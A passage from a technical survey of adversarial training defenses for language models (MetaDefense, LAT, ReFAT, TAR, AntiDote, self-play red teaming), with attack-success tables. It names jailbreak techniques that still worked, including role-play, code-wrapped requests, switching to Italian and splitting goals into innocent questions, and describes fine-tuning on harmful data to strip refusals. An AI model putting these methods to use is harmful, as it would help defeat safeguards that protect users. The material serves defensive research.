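*MetaDefense* (Jiang and Pan, 2025) is another method with no inner step, although its name suggests meta-learning. It trains a language model with the ordinary next-token loss to predict whether a request or a partly written answer is harmful. Before answering, the system appends a question asking whether the request is harmful or harmless and compares the probabilities of those two words. If "harmful" is more likely, it refuses. Otherwise it starts to answer and repeats the check on the text so far after at most 32 more tokens, or sooner if the prediction is less certain.

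The aim is to keep a model safe when customers fine-tune it through a company's service. Jiang and Pan first trained the model on 5,000 plain harmful requests, half with harmful answers and half with refusals, plus 5,000 harmless examples. They then played the attacker and fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. In three of the four tests, the harmful examples used a jailbreak template that the defender's training had not included. These are the attack success rates for Llama-2-7B, averaged over three fine-tuning tasks:

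| Defense | Plain requests | Dictated opening | Role-play | Ban on refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised refusal training | 38.8% | 78.2% | 58.9% | 60.2% |
| Booster | 3.5% | 63.6% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| Separate classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| MetaDefense | 1.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% | 4.1% |

Booster is a defense designed to limit how much harmful fine-tuning can reduce the loss on harmful answers. It worked well when the attacker used plain requests but poorly with the three new templates. MetaDefense did much better on all three, as did a separate classifier that needed twice the memory. Most of MetaDefense's benefit comes from checking the request before answering. Attack success was between 1.4% and 7.5% with only that check, and between 10.4% and 32.8% with only the check on partial answers.

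These results suggest that asking a model to classify a request can work better on new disguises than training it to refuse. The evidence on over-refusal is weaker. The share of harmless requests wrongly flagged stayed below 1.4%, but the harmless requests came from movie-review sentiment, news classification and school mathematics, which are easy to tell apart from requests for help with a crime. Harmless role-play or harmless questions about dangerous chemicals would be a harder test.

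## Inner levels that generate new attacks

Training on known attack families covers only jailbreaks that somebody has already collected. An inner step can instead generate attacks against the model's current weights during training and search again after each update. The attack may be a prompt or a change to the model's internal activations that no user could make directly. In both cases the model trains only on attacks the generator can produce, so results on attacks from other sources matter most.

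### The min-max objective

In min-max training, the inner step searches for an attack $\delta$ while the weights stay fixed. With harmless data added, the objective from earlier becomes

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_h}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell(x,\delta,y;w)\Big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_b}\big[\ell(x,y;w)\big].$$

Here $\ell(x,\delta,y;w)$ is the loss on the target refusal $y$ when the request $x$ comes with the attack $\delta$. The set $\Delta$ contains the attacks the search may use, such as all 20-token suffixes or all changes to the activations up to a certain size. As before, $D_h$ contains harmful requests and $D_b$ contains harmless ones.

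Unlike MLDG, min-max training can use the same request in both levels, because the attack makes the levels differ. The developer therefore doesn't have to divide attack families between them. But the min-max loss depends only on attacks in $\Delta$, so a model can score perfectly and still fail against attacks outside $\Delta$.

The two-weight model from the earlier worked example shows how the updates differ. In that model, $p$ multiplies a wrapper cue, $q$ multiplies harmful intent, and every harmful request should score 1. If an attacker can set the cue's strength $c$ to any value from $-2$ to $2$, a harmful request scores $cp + q$. At $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.5$, the attacker's best choice is $c = -2$, which lowers the score to 0.1.

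| Training | Gradient for $(p, q)$ | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | $(-0.2,\,-0.6)$ | raises both |
| Full MLDG | $(-0.10,\,-0.54)$ | raises both |
| Min-max, $c$ from $-2$ to $2$ | $(1.8,\,-0.9)$ | lowers the wrapper cue, raises intent |
| Min-max, $c$ from $0$ to $2$ | $(0,\,-0.5)$ | leaves the wrapper cue alone, raises intent |

Min-max training directly penalizes the model's reliance on the wrapper, but only if the attacker can reverse the cue. If the attacker can only weaken it, training does not push $p$ down at this point. The choice of $\Delta$ therefore has the same role as the data split in MLDG.

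Many searches pursue a slightly different goal from the outer loss. Instead of making the refusal as unlikely as possible, a targeted attack makes one particular harmful answer $\tilde y$ likely. The attack it finds, $\delta^*$, is then usually not at the peak of the refusal loss, and the earlier argument for ignoring its dependence on the weights no longer holds exactly. The full gradient of the outer loss is

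$$\nabla_w \ell(x,\delta^*,y;w) + \left(\frac{\partial \delta^*}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta\, \ell(x,\delta^*,y;w).$$

In practice, developers treat the attack as fixed and drop the second term. This keeps the compute needed for training low, but the update doesn't account for how the next attack will change in response.

### Latent adversarial training

Prompts are hard to search because they are made of discrete tokens, which can't be changed slightly to see whether the loss rises. The best-known suffix search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then has to test them one by one. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead attacks the model's activations, which are continuous, so gradient steps can adjust them directly.

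Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a targeted version of LAT. Split the model into $f_w$, which turns a prompt into activations at some layer, and $g_w$, which turns those activations into a reply. The inner step solves

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \ell\big(g_w(f_w(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big),$$

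where $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. The outer step then minimizes the loss on the refusal, $\ell(g_w(f_w(x)+\delta^*),\,y)$. An untargeted version maximizes the refusal loss in the inner step and needs no harmful answer. It did about as well as the targeted version under some attacks and much worse under others, perhaps because a disturbance can make a refusal unlikely just by making the model write nonsense.

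For the jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed four layers at once, and only at the prompt's token positions. Their inner loss also pushed the model away from the refusal, and their outer loss pushed it away from the harmful answer. One language model wrote the harmful requests, starting from examples in AdvBench, and another supplied the harmful answers. To preserve normal behavior in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they penalized differences from the original model's predictions on harmless conversations. The table below shows attack success rates for that model. The last column gives results for LAT combined with attacks on the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens.

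| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt refined by another model (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Forced opening words | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimized tokens (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Optimized suffix (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many harmful examples plus a suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

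The training data contained no jailbreak prompts, so the improvement over refusal training is evidence that robustness to disturbed activations transfers to real attacks. The improvement can't be attributed to LAT alone, because the method in the last column also includes the embedding attacks. This combined method took about nine times as much computation as refusal training and lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%. In the experiments on Llama 2, R2D2, which searches for suffixes during training, took 6,558 times as much computation as refusal training.

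The success rates may be too high, since a manual check suggested that in some cases most of the successes counted by the automatic judge were false positives. But Sheshadri and colleagues still found working jailbreaks by hand.

Training a model to refuse when its activations are disturbed can prepare it for jailbreak prompts because every jailbreak works by changing activations. If the model refuses under all disturbances up to size $\epsilon$, it also refuses any jailbreak whose whole effect amounts to such a disturbance. A long role-play prompt doesn't fit this description well, because it adds hundreds of tokens that later layers can draw on and may move the activations much further than $\epsilon$. The search also finds only one disturbance per request and can miss others that would break refusal.

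### Removing the refusal direction

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, replaced the search with a formula. Their method, ReFAT, uses the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. Let $\hat r$ be that direction at some layer, scaled to length 1. The attack removes it from the activations $h$:

$$h' = h - (\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r.$$

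There is no inner loss to optimize. The outer loss on harmful requests applies the attack with probability $\rho$, and harmless requests keep their normal activations:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_h}\big[\rho\,\ell(x,h',y;w) + (1-\rho)\,\ell(x,h,y;w)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_b}\big[\ell(x,h,y;w)\big].$$

Since training moves the refusal direction, Yu and colleagues recompute it every four updates from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

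Yu and colleagues justify this attack by showing that real jailbreaks have a similar effect. In three models, four kinds of successful jailbreak shifted the activations partly opposite to the refusal direction, and restoring the usual strength of that direction made all four much less successful. They also argue that removing the direction is close to the worst possible disturbance, because the refusal directions from the last few layers beat nearly all of 99 random directions. This evidence is weaker because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any useful one, so an optimized disturbance could still be far worse.

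The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The passes count trips through the network per training example, relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training | GCG suffix | PAIR | Handwritten jailbreaks | Direction removed | Forward and backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 7.1% | 53.3% | – |
| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 7.2% | 50.8% | 1 and 1 |
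| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 6.3% | 43.9% | 2,566 and 6 |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 6.3% | 45.0% | 11 and 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 1.5 and 1 |

Refusal training and ReFAT use the same data here and differ only in that ReFAT removes the direction during training. This inner step more than halved the success rates of GCG and PAIR on Llama 3. On Mistral-7B, it cut GCG's success rate from 57.5% to 16.6% and PAIR's from 43.4% to 21.8%. It didn't help against handwritten jailbreaks on Gemma-7B, which worked 9.9% of the time with or without it.

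Refusal training alone did much better in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, perhaps because their version also trains the model away from harmful answers. The LAT row is a rougher comparison because it comes from the model they released, which had different training data. ReFAT's clearest advantage over LAT is against removal of the direction, the attack used in ReFAT's training. On real prompts, LAT does better against GCG and ReFAT does better against PAIR.

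Some suffixes still got past ReFAT by making the model answer in Italian or in very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues point out that these responses are very different from the plain English requests they used to compute the refusal direction, and they suggest computing it from more varied language.

### Varied directions without a target answer

*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that LAT and ReFAT train against too narrow a range of failures. LAT steers towards one fixed answer and ReFAT removes one direction, so the disturbed model mostly just complies. Real jailbreaks also make models answer in character, in code or in another language.

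Their inner step learns a set of directions $v_1,\dots,v_K$, each of length 1, and adds them to the activations at an early layer one at a time. It then measures how each direction changes the activations at a later layer, averaged over a batch of harmful requests:

$$c_k = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_h}\big[h_{\text{late}}(x;v_k) - h_{\text{late}}(x)\big].$$

The inner level maximizes the nuclear norm $\|[c_1,\dots,c_K]\|_*$, the sum of the singular values of the matrix whose columns are these changes. Two changes of length 1 in the same direction give a nuclear norm of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, and two perpendicular ones give 2. The norm therefore grows when the changes are large and when they point in different directions. Averaging over requests also favors directions that have the same effect on every request, because inconsistent changes cancel out.

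This objective works even though nothing in it refers to harm. The model normally refuses these requests, so a large, consistent change in the later layers tends to stop it from refusing. In one run with 64 directions, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% with random directions to 72% after two steps, then stayed above 60%.

The outer step trains the model to refuse harmful requests under every direction:

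$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_h}\,\mathbb{E}_{k}\big[-\log \pi_w(y\mid x, v_k)\big].$$

On harmless requests, it penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's predictions with $v_k$ added differ from the original model's predictions without it. The trained model therefore can't treat a disturbance alone as a sign of harm. ReFAT lacks this safeguard because it disturbs only the harmful requests.

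Chen and colleagues compared the methods on seven attacks. They scored the harmfulness of each answer on a scale up to 100, so the results aren't attack success rates. The code-based attack hides a request inside a programming task.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: mean score | Code-based attack | Over-refusal | Llama-3-8B: mean score | Code-based attack | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.4 | 23.3 | 5.6% | 15.7 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
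| Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 19.9 | 21.5% | 6.6 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| ReFAT | 8.9 | 18.9 | 16.7% | 7.2 | 18.7 | 29.9% |
| Target-free | 4.1 | 6.3 | 12.5% | 4.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% |

The code-based attack is the most informative of the seven. LAT and ReFAT hardly reduced its success rate, although they did well against most of the others. Target-free training cut it by more than half on both models, with no coded prompts in its training data. All three methods increased over-refusal. Target-free training roughly doubled it, even though its training data included harmless requests from a separate part of the same over-refusal benchmark.

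Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the diversity of the directions. In their test on Qwen, training on the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training on all 512, and both beat training on a single targeted direction. But they didn't test 64 similar directions, so the gain over a single direction could come from the number of directions rather than their diversity. Finding 64 directions takes about 0.8 seconds, roughly as long as LAT needs to find one, though it requires much more memory.

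*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) also simulates jailbroken activations without using any jailbreaks. Its outer step trains a small component that adjusts activations while the model runs, pushing jailbroken ones back towards refusal and leaving harmless ones alone. Attack success was mostly below 5% across three models and six well-known jailbreak families. The simulated activations also covered more of the space that real jailbreaks occupy as training went on, which suggests that the generator produces relevant activations.

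### A shared starting point for suffix attacks

Attacks on activations take little compute, but a real attacker usually has to send text. In *Adversarial Tuning*, Liu, Xu and Liu (2024) generate text attacks for training and use two-level learning to speed up the search. They estimate that GCG can take 20 minutes to find one suffix for a 7-billion-parameter model, which is far too slow for a training loop.

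They first group harmful requests by the similarity of their embeddings. For each group $D_j$, the outer level looks for a shared suffix $u_j$ that makes the model begin an agreeable reply $\hat y$ to every request in the group:

$$u_j = \arg\min_u \sum_{x\in D_j} \ell(x\oplus u,\,\hat y),$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. The search keeps a batch of changes to the suffix only if they raise the attack success rate on requests from other groups. The inner level then starts from $u_j$ and adapts the suffix to each individual request.

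This applies MAML's idea to the attack, since the outer level looks for a starting point from which a short search is enough, but it doesn't differentiate through the individual searches as MAML does. Starting from the shared suffix reduced the average search from 313 iterations to 20, while an ordinary universal suffix reduced it to 92.

The defender's training has no such structure. Liu and colleagues pair the finished attacks with safe answers in which GPT-4 explains why the request is harmful. They then fine-tune the defender on these pairs with the ordinary next-token loss. In a second stage, an attacking model uses feedback from a judge to rewrite requests as fluent jailbreaks, and the defender trains on those too. Meta-learning therefore helps produce the attacks, but no loss measures how well the defender's refusals carry over to other attacks.

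The trained models resisted nearly every attack in the tests. On harmful requests absent from training, the average success rate of five attacks fell from 52.2% to 0.2% on Vicuna-13B and from 8.2% to 0.0% on Llama-2-7B, as judged by a GPT model. Liu and colleagues call these jailbreaks unknown because the requests are new, but the five attack methods are the same as in their test of known jailbreaks. Three of them, GCG and two methods in which a model refines the prompt, are close to the attacks the defender trained on.

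Liu and colleagues' ablation is better evidence of transfer. After the suffix stage alone, the success rate of a fluent jailbreak method on the new requests fell from 37% to 10%, and the second stage brought it to 1%. The suffixes may not account for all of the first drop, because the model also learned from GPT-4's explanations, and in earlier experiments reasoning about safety made unfamiliar attacks less successful without any examples of them. Liu and colleagues don't compare defenders trained with and without the shared starting point, so its only proven benefit is speed.

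The finished attacks are also useful for training other models. Fine-tuning Qwen1.5-7B on attacks made for Llama-2-7B cut the success rate of AutoDAN, a method that evolves jailbreaks from handwritten prompts, from 90% to 0%. Since a fixed dataset was enough here, there is less reason to run the inner search against each new model, at least at this level of difficulty.

### Attackers that learn

The searches described so far restart for each request or batch, but a learned attacker can reuse what worked before. In AntiDote, a defense against tampering, the learned attacker produces harmful changes to the model's weights rather than prompts.

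*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* describes a loop with separate attack and defense models. Its Meta-Attacker is a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The original defender, RR, had already undergone training that disrupts its internal processing of harmful content.

1. GPT-4o extracts attack strategies from ten papers about jailbreaks, and the Meta-Attacker applies them to a pool of harmful goals.
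2. For each goal that fails, the Meta-Attacker reads the failed attempts and proposes new strategies and prompts.
3. Two judge models identify the successes, and the Meta-Attacker fine-tunes on them.
4. The defender fine-tunes on the successful prompts paired with refusals, along with harmless data. The loop then returns to step 2.

The inner level is a training run for the attacker, and the outer level is ordinary refusal training on the attacks it found. The researchers ran the loop twice and tested each pairing on 100 new goals. They counted a goal as a success if at least one of eight prompts worked. The last column shows how well the attacks transferred to a model trained with LAT, which was not used in the loop.

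| Meta-Attacker | Original defender | Defender after round 1 | Defender after round 2 | LAT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55% | – | – | 39% |
| After round 1 | 73% | 4% | – | 57% |
| After round 2 | – | 9% | 7% | 60% |

LAT had done well on most standard benchmark attacks, so the 57% and 60% against the LAT model suggest that robustness to those attacks can hide large gaps. The drop from 73% to 4% is less impressive than it looks, because the attacks come from the same attacker whose successes the defender had just trained on. The paper classes them as unseen only because the goals are new. The final fall from 9% to 7% is a difference of two goals and could easily be due to chance.

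Four of the five attacks from outside the loop hardly worked on the original defender, which left little room for improvement. The fifth, an adaptive attack that fits its prompts to the model under test, succeeded 100% of the time on the original defender, 96% after one round and 38% after two. Even after two rounds, the defender was far more vulnerable to this attack than to its training partner. The average score on eleven capability tests barely changed, although accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75% to 68%.

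A developer can also use several existing attackers. In each round, *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs three automated attack tools against the current model and keeps the prompts that succeed. GPT-4o then helps choose among combinations of attack data, training methods and settings. A new model replaces the current one only if it is safer on validation data and stays within a set tolerance of the original model on instruction following and willingness to answer harmless requests.

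ReSI's tests include two attack methods outside the training pool. H-CoT hijacks a model's written reasoning about safety, and X-Teaming uses several agents to adapt an attack over a long conversation. MAGIC, the comparison in the last column, uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker and a defender against each other.

| Model | Accepted rounds | H-CoT success | X-Teaming success | X-Teaming success after MAGIC |
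|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 72% → 4% | 80.5% → 17.0% | 17.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 98% → 18% | 100% → 27.7% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 100% → 0% | 98.7% → 37.7% | 97.5% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 82% → 6% | 64.8% → 43.4% | – |

Among the loops with a learned attacker, this one has the best evidence of transfer to unfamiliar techniques. After training, all four models were more resistant to X-Teaming than GPT-5.6-Luna, which had the lowest attack success rate (56.7%) of the four frontier models compared. Compliance with harmless requests rose in two of the trained models and fell by 2.8 percentage points in the other two.

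The results don't show that repeating the loop caused the improvement. ReSI searches over training methods as well as attacks, and its options include reinforcement learning and harmless prompts that match the harmful ones. Safin-1 had only one accepted round, so its gains came from collecting attacks once and training on them.

### Self-play with replay

In self-play, one model takes both roles. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, give a model a harmful goal, have it write a jailbreak, and then have it answer that jailbreak as the defender. A judge scores the answer $s$ from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful), which sets the rewards for the two roles:

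$$r_{\text{att}} = \frac{s-1}{4}, \qquad r_{\text{def}} = \frac{5-s}{4}.$$

Reinforcement learning maximizes $\lambda r_{\text{att}} + r_{\text{def}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the attack reward. The two rewards always add up to 1, so this total equals $\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{def}}$. With $\lambda = 1$ the total is constant, and a model trained on this total would learn nothing. Training therefore needs to credit the attack reward to the jailbreak and the defense reward to the answer.

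The method also keeps a pool of failures, made up of goals for which the attack was weak and jailbreaks that the defender answered. It replays item $i$ according to the priority

$$(1-\bar r_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward on that item, $n_i$ is how often the model has replayed it and $N$ is the size of the pool. Like the formula in STAIR's tree search, this balances known weaknesses against neglected cases. Items leave the pool once the model handles them well enough.

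On Llama-3-8B, the average success rate of six attacks fell from 68.4% to 2.1%. It was 4.6% without replay and 5.9% with separate models for attack and defense, so the basic loop accounts for most of the reduction. The success rate of GCG, one of the six, fell from 78.4% to 1.5%. GCG uses strings of odd tokens that a language model wouldn't normally write, so this drop suggests that the robustness transfers beyond the generated attacks. But none of the baselines is plain refusal training on the same 5,000 goals, so the results don't show how much the generated attacks contribute. Yu and colleagues measured only 27% for GCG on the unmodified Llama-3-8B, so absolute rates from the two papers aren't comparable.

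Self-play also has drawbacks. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems dropped from 84.5% to 75.3%. The attacker and defender share weights, so anyone who releases the trained defender releases a capable attacker too. Jailbreaks from the trained system worked on 59% of requests to GPT-4o.

### Where the attacks stop varying

An attacker rewarded only for success has no incentive to find a second trick while the first still works. Retraining the defender to resist the first trick creates that incentive. In the Lifelong Safety Alignment loop, role-play and fictional scenarios made up about a quarter of the successful strategies in round 1 but less than 5% in round 2, as technical language and hypothetical questions replaced them. The Meta-Attacker also began splitting a goal into a series of innocent-looking technical questions, a technique absent from the ten papers it started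 with.

But its success rate in that round was only 9%. A low rate could mean that the defender has become robust or that the attacker can no longer produce new attacks, and the 38% success of the adaptive attack suggests that the attacker's limits were at least part of the reason. The choice of attacker has a large effect. After one round against the original defender, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model succeeded 52% of the time and an ordinary chat model of the same size only 8%, so a developer who had used the chat model would have found few weaknesses to train on.

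Wang and colleagues conclude from their self-play results that competition alone is enough to produce diverse attacks. They base this on self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the prompts share. Two prompts can share few words and still use the same trick, so self-BLEU is a poor measure of the number of attack families. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the starting goals and the base model's limits affect how varied the attacks are.

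The same question arises for attacks on activations. Target-free training improved as the number of directions grew from 16 to 64 and gained little beyond that. Chen and colleagues grouped the harmful outputs for each request by meaning and measured the entropy of the groups, which reached about 0.70. With natural logarithms, that is about the entropy of two equally common kinds of answer. So 64 directions may produce only a couple of kinds of failure per request, even if these differ between requests. They also note that adding a vector to the activations only moves them in a straight line from their current values, while real jailbreaks may follow more complicated paths.

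ReSI draws on three attack tools, but its loop ended after only one to three accepted rounds for all four models because no further update passed its checks. At that point, X-Teaming, an attack the loop had never trained on, still succeeded 17% to 43% of the time. More rounds with the same tools and training methods would probably not have fixed this, but adding new attack tools or recombining known tricks from a dictionary of jailbreak skills might.

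## Inner levels that simulate harmful fine-tuning

Someone with a copy of a model's weights can often remove its refusals without a jailbreak, by briefly fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. A developer can prepare for this by simulating that fine-tuning in the inner step and training the model to keep refusing afterwards. The simulated attack changes the weights, not the prompt, so any resistance to jailbreak prompts would be a side effect.

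### How tampering differs from a jailbreak

A jailbreak $\delta$ changes the prompt, while tampering adds a change $\Delta$ to the weights and leaves the prompt as it is. For a harmful request $x$ with refusal $y$, a jailbreak attacker tries to raise the refusal loss $\ell(x\oplus\delta,\,y;\,w)$, and someone tampering with the weights tries to raise $\ell(x,\,y;\,w+\Delta)$. A successful change to the weights affects every later request, whereas a jailbreak that works on one request may fail on the next.

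Developers also have fewer ways to respond to tampering after releasing a model's weights. A company that hosts its own model can filter prompts and answers, and retrain the model when a new jailbreak appears. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that access rules and filters can't constrain people who run the weights on their own machines. Nobody can withdraw a released model either, so the defense has to be in the weights from the start. The problem is milder when a company lets customers fine-tune a closed model on uploaded data, because the company still controls the training.

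### How TAR trains against tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues call their method Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They assume an attacker who can run several hundred steps of fine-tuning but has far less compute than pretraining requires. Training has five steps.

1. Start from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training.
2. Sample a simulated attack, which consists of a harmful dataset and a learning rate, and fine-tune a temporary copy of the model for 64 steps.
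3. At several points along that run, compute a tamper-resistance loss on examples that the simulated attack did not train on.
4. Compute a second loss, for retained capability, on ordinary text at the weights from before the attack.
5. Add the two gradients, update the original weights, discard the copy and return to step 2.

Writing $A(w)$ for the weights after attack $A$, the objective is

$$\min_w\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(A(w))\big] + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\,L_{\text{ret}}(w).$$

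The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between resistance and usefulness. The retained-capability loss is

$$L_{\text{ret}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\ell_{\text{LM}}(x;w) + \|h_w(x) - h_{w_0}(x)\|^2\Big],$$

where $\ell_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token loss and $h_w(x)$ are the model's activations on the text. The second term penalizes activations that drift away from those of the starting model $w_0$.

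To reduce computation, TAR uses first-order gradients and reuses each run. Measuring the loss every four steps of a 64-step run gives 16 attacks, of 4 to 64 steps, which would take 544 steps to run separately. The 16 attacks share the same data and learning rate, though, so they are much less varied than 16 separately sampled attacks would be.

The objective's safety loss applies only to the attacked weights $A(w)$, not to the released weights $w$, so the model's behavior before tampering depends on the initial safeguard and on whatever carries over from the attacked weights. In an ablation, Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to lose its knowledge of dangerous biology, with and without the initial safeguard, and tested it with multiple-choice questions, where lower accuracy is better. With the safeguard, accuracy was 28.1% before tampering and averaged 35.2% after it. Without the safeguard,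 it was 47.3% before and 35.5% after, so the model was less safe as released than after an attack. MAML has the same mismatch between adapted and deployed weights.

### Why negating the attacker's loss fails

The attacker fine-tunes to lower the loss $L_H$ on harmful text, so an obvious choice for the defender is to raise that same loss after the attack:

$$L_{\text{TR}}(A(w)) = -L_H(A(w)).$$

An earlier method for smaller language models did this. One problem is that $L_H$, the negative log-probability of the harmful text, grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training can diverge.

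The other problem is that the model can learn to make the attacker's loss very high in the first few steps and leave it low afterwards, as Tamirisa and colleagues found. Averaging the loss over the run can hide this. A loss of 100 at the first of 16 measuring points and 1 at the other 15 averages about 7.2. A steady loss of 7 scores slightly worse but is a far better defense, because an attacker can train past the first few steps. Capping the loss did not fix the problem in their experiments.

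For dangerous knowledge, TAR instead maximizes the entropy of the model's predictions after the attack, which pushes them towards a uniform guess over all tokens. Entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which for Llama 3 is $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$, so a high value at one point can't make up for low values elsewhere. By the end of training, entropy was high along the whole simulated attack. In one test attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, although the simulated attacks had lasted only 64 steps. Training with longer simulated attacks kept the loss high for longer.

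For refusals, TAR uses the DPO loss after the attack, because a uniform guess over all tokens would produce gibberish rather than a useful refusal. The simulated attacker trains the model on harmful answers, and the outer loss then rewards the attacked model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. After 100 outer steps, the model almost always preferred the refusal throughout the simulated attacks.

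### TAR on dangerous knowledge

Most of the evidence for TAR concerns unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. The tests use multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, where guessing scores 25%. A low score means the model can't answer, whether or not it would refuse. Tamirisa and colleagues averaged the results over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table includes LLMU, which held up best among the four unlearning methods they compared with TAR.

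| Topic | No safeguard | LLMU, before → after tampering | TAR, before → after tampering | General knowledge, original → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 29.9% → 61.3% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 30.1% → 44.3% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 27.6% → 41.3% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

Tampering restored most of what LLMU had removed but very little of what TAR had removed. TAR lowered general knowledge scores by about 11 percentage points before any attack. Attacked TAR models also tended to lose general ability, and part of their resistance comes from that loss. Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

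The resistance depends heavily on which attacks the inner level simulates. One kind of attack broke early versions of TAR. Adding a 64-step version of it to the simulated attacks cut biosecurity accuracy after that kind of attack from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. The resistance from min-max training against prompts also depends on which attacks are simulated.

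### TAR on refusals

The refusal results are much weaker. Tamirisa and colleagues tested each model on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, first as released and then after five fine-tuning attacks with harmful conversations. The baselines included RR, which disrupts internal processing of harmful content. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Model | MT-Bench | Jailbreak success before tampering | Jailbreak success after tampering |
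|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| RR | 8.0 | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| R2D2 | 6.0 | 25.0% | 78.3% |
| TAR | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |

TAR had the lowest success rate after tampering, but nearly two thirds of the jailbreaks still worked. That is 8.6 points better than ordinary refusal training on the same base model, at a cost of 1.8 points on MT-Bench. (R2D2 used a different base model, so its row is only a rough comparison.)

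Before tampering, TAR was the most vulnerable model in the table. Jailbreaks worked more than twice as often on it as on the refusal-trained model it started from. The lack of a safety term for the released weights may explain this, as may the 100 steps of ordinary conversation training that Tamirisa and colleagues added at the end to restore helpfulness. Their results don't separate the two effects. They write that reducing jailbreak success before tampering was not a priority and suggest combining TAR with a safeguard like RR.

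### AntiDote's generated weight changes

Each TAR update requires 64 steps of simulated fine-tuning. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) replaces those steps with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. It takes the defender's activations at a given layer on a harmful prompt and, in one pass, produces a harmful low-rank adapter for that layer and prompt.

The two networks train in turn. Let $w'$ be the defender's weights with the harmful adapter attached, and let

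$$g = \log \pi_{w'}(y^h\mid x) - \log \pi_{w'}(y^s\mid x)$$

be the attacked model's preference for the harmful answer $y^h$ over the safe answer $y^s$. On the attacker's turn, the defender stays fixed and the hypernetwork minimizes $-\log\sigma(g)$, which raises $g$. On the defender's turn, the hypernetwork stays fixed and the defender minimizes $-\log\sigma(-g)$, which lowers $g$. The defender's gradient carries the weight $\sigma(g)$ and the attacker's carries $1-\sigma(g)$, so whichever side is losing gets the stronger training signal.

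The defender also trains on ordinary tasks with the harmful adapter removed, and a penalty limits how far its predictions drift from those of the original model. Sanyal and colleagues say this separation keeps the loss of ability small because the attack never distorts the gradients for ordinary tasks. Like TAR, AntiDote has no refusal loss on the unattacked model.

A generated adapter also differs from real tampering in that it fits a single prompt, while a real attacker must find one weight change that works for all prompts. But real attackers can train for as long as they like, and the hypernetwork's output isn't constrained to resemble the result of a long training run.

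Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten models with 0.6 billion to 27 billion weights. They fine-tuned each defended model on data that was 20% harmful, then measured how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful test prompts. The averages below are based on their results for each model.

| Defense | Unsafe answers, average | Range over the ten models | Accuracy on the fine-tuning task, average |
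|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 31.5% to 44.2% | 91.6% |
| TAR | 29.0% | 24.1% to 33.0% | 91.6% |
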